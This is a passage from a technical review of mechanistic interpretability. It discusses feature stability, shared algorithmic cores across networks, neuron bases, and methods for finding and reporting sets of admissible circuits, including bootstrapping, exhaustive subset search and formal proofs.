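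The shared subspace is like the total number of binding sites in the antibody model, which the data determined without determining how many were on the tumour. A researcher can study the combined contribution of the unstable features, but should not treat the way one autoencoder divides it as a fact about GPT-2. The combined contribution may not be very informative, because the unstable features' subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

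Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active.

The number of unstable features also depends on how the autoencoder keeps its features sparse. The plain type penalises the sum of the feature activations, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

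| Type | Average active features | Variation in activations explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

The plain type gives nearly reproducible features but a less accurate description. Choosing it only for its reproducibility would be like adding an assumption to get a unique answer. But stability also depends on the network being explained. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. Measuring reproducibility therefore revealed a problem that the explanation scores would not have shown.

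### The same computation in separately trained networks

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for shared structure across networks instead of across autoencoders. An **algorithmic core** is a small subspace of a network's activations that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. The method has three steps:

1. Find the directions in which activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive.
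2. Check that the network still performs the task when only these directions remain, and fails when they are removed.
3. Fit a linear rule for how activations change within the core, for example from one word to the next.

The first test used three small transformers trained to predict a sequence of four symbols, in which each symbol's probability depends only on the one before. Their weights were almost unrelated. In each network, a core of 3 of the 64 dimensions was enough for the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The three cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but after a change of coordinates their contents had a correlation of about 0.99.

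The fitted rules also had almost the same eigenvalues. Suppose a sequence has only two symbols, A and B, and the chance that the next symbol is A is 90% after an A and 30% after a B. In the long run, 75% of symbols are A. If the current symbol is A, the chance of A is 90% one step later and 84% two steps later, so the gap from 75% shrinks from 25 points to 15 and then 9. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.6, which is an eigenvalue of the rule. This eigenvalue doesn't depend on the coordinates. One network could store the gap as a positive number and another as a negative number twice as large, but each step would multiply both numbers by 0.6.

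The four-symbol sequence has three such factors, and all three networks reproduced them. This is partly expected, because a network that predicts the next symbol almost perfectly must represent the four symbols' probabilities somewhere, and these probabilities already determine the factors.

Addition with remainders is a better test, because a network can do it in several ways. Schiffman trained three transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 53. A network can do this by treating numbers as angles, like hours on a clock. Adding 1 could turn the hand by 1/53 of a circle, 2/53, or any other step up to 26/53. All three networks learned this general method, but with different sets of steps.

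When Schiffman kept training the networks with a penalty on large weights, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as the networks added redundant rotations. About the same number of dimensions was still sufficient for the task, but more had to be removed to stop the networks from doing it. A network's core can therefore depend on when researchers examine it and whether they look for what is sufficient or what is necessary.

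Schiffman then examined six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether verbs were singular or plural. In one example, reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Sentences' positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. The models therefore represent grammatical number in a similar way shortly before choosing a verb, though they may work it out differently.

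The name task, in which Chen and colleagues found GPT-2 circuits with few edges in common, required two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last word of the sentence. Together the cores used between 16 and 143 dimensions, and removing both brought performance close to chance in all six models. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts how the second core responds to a change in the first. A rule fitted to the same model explained 77% of the response on average, and a rule fitted to another model explained 60% after the two models' activations were aligned.

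This suggests that different edges can support a similar computation. But Schiffman studied the full models, not Chen and colleagues' separate circuits, so those circuits could still use different methods.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call their measure **congruity**:

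1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged.
2. Check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn each into the other.
3. Repeat this many times. The score is 1 if a network's own variant is closer half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

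If the variant were closer in 80% of comparisons, for example, the score would be 0.4.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The measure can therefore distinguish broad methods and detect partial similarity.

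On the name task, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. It does not directly contradict Schiffman, who did not include Pythia and compared only small parts of the models' activations.

To make the variants for the language model test, Sun and Toneva had to rely on published circuits to identify which components did not matter. This is a weakness that the calibration does not have, because if a network has several circuits for the task, changing components outside the published one could disable another circuit and alter how the network works.

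### Which weight changes matter

Bauer and colleagues found the stiff and sloppy directions of an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters and ten image classes. Its Fisher information matrix had only about ten large eigenvalues, one for each class. The small eigenvalues were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the biological models.

This pattern developed during training, so it was not just a result of having many parameters. The network could still learn the images perfectly with shuffled labels, but the eigenvalues changed differently during training.

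Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, trace much of the pattern to the input data. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.99. Raising both weights by 0.1 typically changes the prediction by about 0.2, but raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it by only about 0.014, because the pixels are nearly equal. The sum of the weights is therefore stiff (eigenvalue 1.99) and their difference is sloppy (eigenvalue 0.01).

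Images, text and sound all contain many correlated inputs like these. Mao and colleagues proved their results for linear models and argue that deep networks behave similarly. In experiments on networks with 0.6 to 50 million weights, 50 dimensions captured 98% of a measure of how the networks' predictions differed during training.

An explanation of the pixel model should therefore not depend on the separate values of w₁ and w₂, since other values with the same sum would predict almost as well. But this is true only for images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. On a checkerboard, neighbouring pixels can be very different, so the difference between the weights matters a lot. Researchers who want to know how a network behaves on unusual inputs cannot ignore a direction just because it is sloppy on ordinary ones.

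A stiff direction can mix weights from every layer, so it is not necessarily a step in the network's computation. Finding one shows that changing the weights along it affects the output, but not how. Bauer and colleagues note that sloppy directions also generally do not line up with a system's individual components.

Rescaling a unit can even change which direction is stiff. Suppose a unit computes v × max(0, wx), and we measure its output at x = 1. If w and v are both 1, the stiff direction changes them equally. If we double w and halve v, the unit computes the same function, but the stiff direction now changes v four times as much as w. Biologists avoid this problem by using logarithms of reaction rates, but logarithms do not work directly for network weights, which can be zero or negative.

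### Whether neurons are the natural units

A normalisation is easier to defend if it follows from the network's design, as it partly does for neurons. In factor analysis, we can rotate the factors without changing the predictions, but rotating a layer of ReLU neurons usually changes what it computes. For example, ReLU turns the inputs (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become about (2.8, 1.4). ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged because they are positive, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

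This distinguishes neurons from rotated directions. The distinction does not apply to the **residual stream**, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, because changes to the surrounding weights can largely compensate for a rotation there.

Even a well-justified choice of units would not help much if nobody could understand the units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that we can understand most neurons. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job.

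*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and makes "John" more likely in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

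Neurons can also give compact explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026).

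An explanation that uses a small share of a network's neurons can still include many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, but the largest needed about 286,000 neurons for each token, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. Results from older networks are also less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a worse basis than principal components for explaining AlexNet, an early image classifier.

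There is a good case for using neurons as the units within these layers of a single network, mainly because the network's design singles them out. Recent evidence that they are interpretable makes the choice useful. Interpretability alone would be a weak reason, since some autoencoder features had clear explanations but did not reappear with another seed.

Choosing neurons as units does not make a circuit unique. In the made-up XOR network, every neuron had a simple formula, yet two separate pairs of neurons each gave the right answers. The choice also does not settle how to divide up the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects models to store more features in the stream than it has dimensions.

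Neurons are less suitable for comparing separately trained networks. Schiffman's addition networks all used rotations but with different steps, so a neuron in one may not have a counterpart in another.

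## Finding and reporting a set of admissible circuits

Many circuits may still fit after researchers have chosen their units and looked for shared structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations, or in practice a confidence set, instead of one arbitrary member. For circuits, the equally good explanations are the **admissible circuits**, which meet a stated faithfulness tolerance and any other stated requirements.

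The procedure below is a proposal. It combines existing methods but is not an established standard.

1. Fix the behaviour and the inputs that represent it, the intervention, the tolerance and the class of circuits.
2. Search for circuits that are unlike one another, using several methods and a penalty for overlap with the circuits already found.
3. Test each circuit on new inputs, and compare the results with those from randomised networks.
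4. Report which components occur in all the circuits, in some or in none, and give the range of every numerical claim. Describe the search as well.

The first step matters because the choice of ablation alone can reverse the ranking of search methods, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their software includes thirteen search methods, which makes it easier to compare circuits found in different ways.

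For the third step, researchers can run the same search on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, because if the trained network's circuit scores better than all 20 of theirs, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* developed further tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, how localised the behaviour is, and whether the circuit is minimal. Hand-built circuits came close to meeting these criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

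### Four components

Suppose a behaviour depends on four components, A, B, C and D, which contribute 3, 3, 2 and 1. The behaviour survives if the components we keep contribute at least 5 in total. Eight of the 16 subsets pass, and three of these are minimal, meaning that removing any component makes them fail.

| Minimal circuit | Total | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 50% |
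| A and C | 5 | 60% |
| B and C | 5 | 0% |

No component occurs in all three circuits. A, B and C each occur in two, and D occurs in none. A's share of the behaviour ranges from 0 to 60%, so a researcher who found only the second circuit would wrongly conclude that most of the behaviour has to come from A.

We can narrow the set by also requiring a circuit to predict the effect of removing any single component from the full network. The full network still works after any such removal, because at least 6 of its 9 points remain. The circuit of A and B fails without A, because only 3 points remain, and the other two pairs fail in the same way. The only minimal circuit that passes is A, B and C together, and A's share of it is 37.5%. This circuit also matches the full network when we remove several components at once.

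Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, discuss a stronger form of this requirement, called completeness. In their example, a complete circuit must contain both a main component and a backup that works only when the main one is missing. They think one can argue for or against including the backup. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about the backup, but someone who wants to know what the network normally does may prefer to leave it out.

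They also show why researchers should try removing groups of components. Suppose one component does the whole task, while two others always output 1 and −1. Removing either of those two makes the result wrong, so both look necessary, but removing both changes nothing because their outputs cancel.

The tolerance affects the answer too. The table shows what happens in the four-component example if we change the total that the behaviour requires.

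| Required total | Minimal circuits | Components in every admissible circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A; B; C and D | none |
| 5 | A and B; A and C; B and C | none |
| 7 | A, B and C; A, B and D | A and B |
| 8 | A, B and C | A, B and C |

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

Yavuz ran an exhaustive search of this kind on small language models, using two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, to try to change the answer, for example from Scar to Simba. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

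These subsets are enough to change an answer, whereas a circuit has to produce the answer by itself. But we can ask the same questions about the size and uniqueness of both.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Smallest subset that was enough (median and range) | Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1 to 6) | 3 of 10 |
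| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1 to 8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1 to 7) | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma.

Separate alternative circuits existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and for 4 of the 13 on which its preference was stronger. These exact numbers are only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results. Similarly, in the four-component example, the minimal circuits share no components when the required total is 3, but share A and B when it is 7.

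The search was complete only within the 12 selected neurons, so even when all the working subsets overlapped, there could have been an alternative among the model's other neurons. If two subsets that share no neurons both work, neither is indispensable, at least judging by the model's scores for the two answers. Yavuz did not check these alternatives by letting the model write out its answer.

Yavuz's experiment on capital cities shows why the choice of control matters. The effect of setting the 12 selected neurons to zero was convincing by the usual standards. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect, the selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect, and setting the whole group to zero had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions.

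Only the test that substituted values from other capital questions revealed a problem, because it changed almost nothing. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, those values should have weakened the preference for Paris. The neurons probably supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any question of this type.

The same control gave a mixed result for the two-step questions. Copying activations from an unrelated question reduced the preference for the right answer by 85% to 92%, depending on the model. Copying them from the matching first step reduced it by more than 150%, which reversed the preference. These neurons carry information about the question, but part of their effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying Simba.

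Yavuz recommends reporting a control of this kind, the sizes of all the subsets that work, and the margin by which the model's original answer outscored the alternatives.

### Sampling error and non-uniqueness

Two searches can return different circuits even when only one circuit is right. Suppose the required total in our example is 8, so A, B and C form the only minimal circuit. A search that uses too few inputs might overestimate D, underestimate C and return A, B and D. More inputs would correct this mistake. But if the required total is 5, there are three minimal circuits however many inputs we use.

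Researchers can measure sampling error by **bootstrapping**. They draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and rerun the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this 100 times for each combination of three language models and three tasks. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by only 56% on average. The overlap was 79% when they generated new prompts and 80% when they paraphrased the old ones.

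They note that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. The bootstrapped circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so many would fail any reasonable tolerance. Disagreement between such circuits is evidence about the search, but not about how many admissible circuits exist.

Comparing circuits with similar errors is more informative. In one Llama model, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the task of completing a date range with a year later than the one given. The circuits had only 3 edges in common, but they differed from the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs.

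Better methods can remove some of the instability. The most common methods change the input gradually from one prompt to another and estimate how much each edge contributes along the way. They usually multiply an edge's average effect by the total change in its activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the effect at each step by the change at that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the resulting circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more. Some of the earlier variation must therefore have come from estimation error.

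Bootstrapping cannot show that a circuit is unique. Suppose a search starts with all four components and tries to remove D, then C, B and A, removing each only if the rest still total at least 5. It will return A and B. If the contributions are well measured, it will return the same pair from all 100 bootstrap samples, even though two other pairs also total at least 5. If it tries the components in the opposite order, it will return B and C every time.

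Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 80% in at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is a useful check on whether a search is repeatable. They also describe the bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation to a probability distribution over circuits. But how often a circuit appears depends on the search as well as the network, so appearing in 90% of samples doesn't mean a circuit has a 90% chance of being the right one.

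Researchers can check whether two circuits are real alternatives by testing both on the same large set of new inputs. If the tolerance is 95% agreement with the full model and there are 1,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. A circuit that agrees on more than about 96.1% of inputs very probably passes, and one below about 93.9% very probably fails. Between these limits, the result is uncertain. If both circuits clearly pass, the difference between them is not just sampling error.

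### One circuit for several mechanisms

Searches can also disagree because the behaviour being explained is defined too broadly. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 had to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits formed two groups according to the wording of the sentence. They overlapped considerably within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. The model may therefore use different circuits for different wordings, even if it uses only one for each wording.

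Searching for one circuit across a mixed set of inputs can hide the fact that the model handles them with different mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In a Llama model, the circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than no circuit. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined edges from both, so its high scores did not mean that the model used a single mechanism.

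Rai and colleagues then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two names and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. The new inputs in step 3 should therefore include new wordings and levels of difficulty, with a separate score for each.

An overall average is not enough to show that a circuit is within the tolerance for every subset of prompts. An average of 95% could mean 100% on nine tenths of the prompts and 50% on the rest. Chen and colleagues reason that a circuit within the tolerance for a whole set of prompts is also within it for any subset. This is true if every prompt has to meet the tolerance, but not if only the average does.

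Some poor scores on individual prompts are harmless, though. A common measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. If the full model changes a probability by 0.01 and the circuit changes it by 0.21, the ratio is 21, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the two effects differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extremely bad scores usually came from such small denominators, so researchers should report the difference as well as the ratio.

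### What an incomplete search can miss

The main obstacle to this procedure is that researchers can rarely find every admissible circuit. Even 31 components have more than 2 billion subsets. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges, and the number of subsets of those edges has nearly 10,000 digits.

A range based on an incomplete search can be too narrow. Suppose a search of the four-component network finds the circuits {A, B} and {A, C} but misses {B, C}. The researcher would report that A occurs in every circuit and contributes 50% to 60% of the total, when the true range is 0 to 60%. An outer bound would include all the possible values.

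Testing these two circuits on more inputs would not reveal the third. The range also has no known coverage, because nobody knows how likely the search was to miss an important circuit.

The true range is at least as wide as the one found. But a claim that a component occurs in all admissible circuits, or in none, is provisional. It is more accurate to say that the component occurred in all, or none, of the 20 circuits found.

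Researchers should also try to disprove such claims directly. If A has occurred in every circuit so far, they can forbid A and search again, which in our example leads to B and C. For a numerical claim, they can search for the admissible circuits that give the smallest and largest values, as Fisher and colleagues did for the models in a Rashomon set. If these searches find no counterexample, the claim becomes more credible but could still be false.

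### Circuits with proofs

Proofs can replace some of this searching in small networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that proves statements about every input in a continuous region. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network and used the software to check that the two outputs never differed by more than the tolerance for any input close to any of three given images.

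They compared this search with an ordinary one that tested circuits only on the images themselves. The table shows how many circuits from the ordinary search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the circuits from the first search did so by construction.

| Task | Components | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, ordinary search | Average time, search with proofs |
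|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |

The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for handwritten digits. But the proofs apply only near the chosen images, and proving that one circuit works does not rule out others.

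Hadad and colleagues prove claims about all admissible circuits by using **monotonicity**, which means that adding components to an admissible circuit always leaves it admissible. If the test is monotonic and the behaviour fails when one component is removed from the full network, every admissible circuit must contain that component. Otherwise, the rest of the network is an admissible circuit without it. Checking every component this way takes 31 tests instead of 2 billion for the network that reads digits. In the four-component example, no single removal brings the total below 5, so four tests prove that no component occurs in every admissible circuit.

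Removing larger groups of components gives a lower limit on circuit size. In the example, the behaviour fails if we remove A and B, A and C, or B and C. Every admissible circuit must therefore contain at least one member of each pair, so it needs at least two components. Missing some of these groups can weaken the limit but can't make it wrong, whereas missing some of the circuits can lead to a wrong conclusion. Hadad and colleagues searched for groups of up to three neurons in the digit-recognition network. Some of the circuits they found matched the lower limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass the same test.

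Ordinary tests are often not monotonic. In the made-up XOR network, N₃ and N₄ give the right answers by themselves, but adding N₁ makes the answer wrong when both inputs are 1. Removing N₂ from the full network also causes an error, so a researcher who relied on single removals would wrongly conclude that every circuit needs N₂.

Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a circuit to work for every combination of values that the other components could take within the region. Adding a component to the circuit then sets that component to a value the test already covers. This stricter test can exclude circuits that ordinary ablation would accept, so its results apply to a smaller set of circuits.

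Applying such proofs to large language models would require much better verification software. The digit-reading network has 10,479 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has about 12,000 times as many.

Finding the smallest circuits may remain impractical even with faster software. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this problem are NP-hard for simple layered networks, so no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty, and many of the problems are also hard to solve approximately. These results concern the worst case, so some trained networks may be easier.

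Adolfi and colleagues also identified a more modest goal that researchers can reach quickly. A **quasi-minimal** circuit works by itself and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. To find one, we list the components and remove the first half. If the behaviour survives, we remove more, and if it fails, we put some back. We halve the uncertain part of the list each time until we find a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. For GPT-2's 32,500 edges, this would take about 15 tests. But we only know that this one component matters to the circuit, and listing the components in a different order could produce a different circuit.
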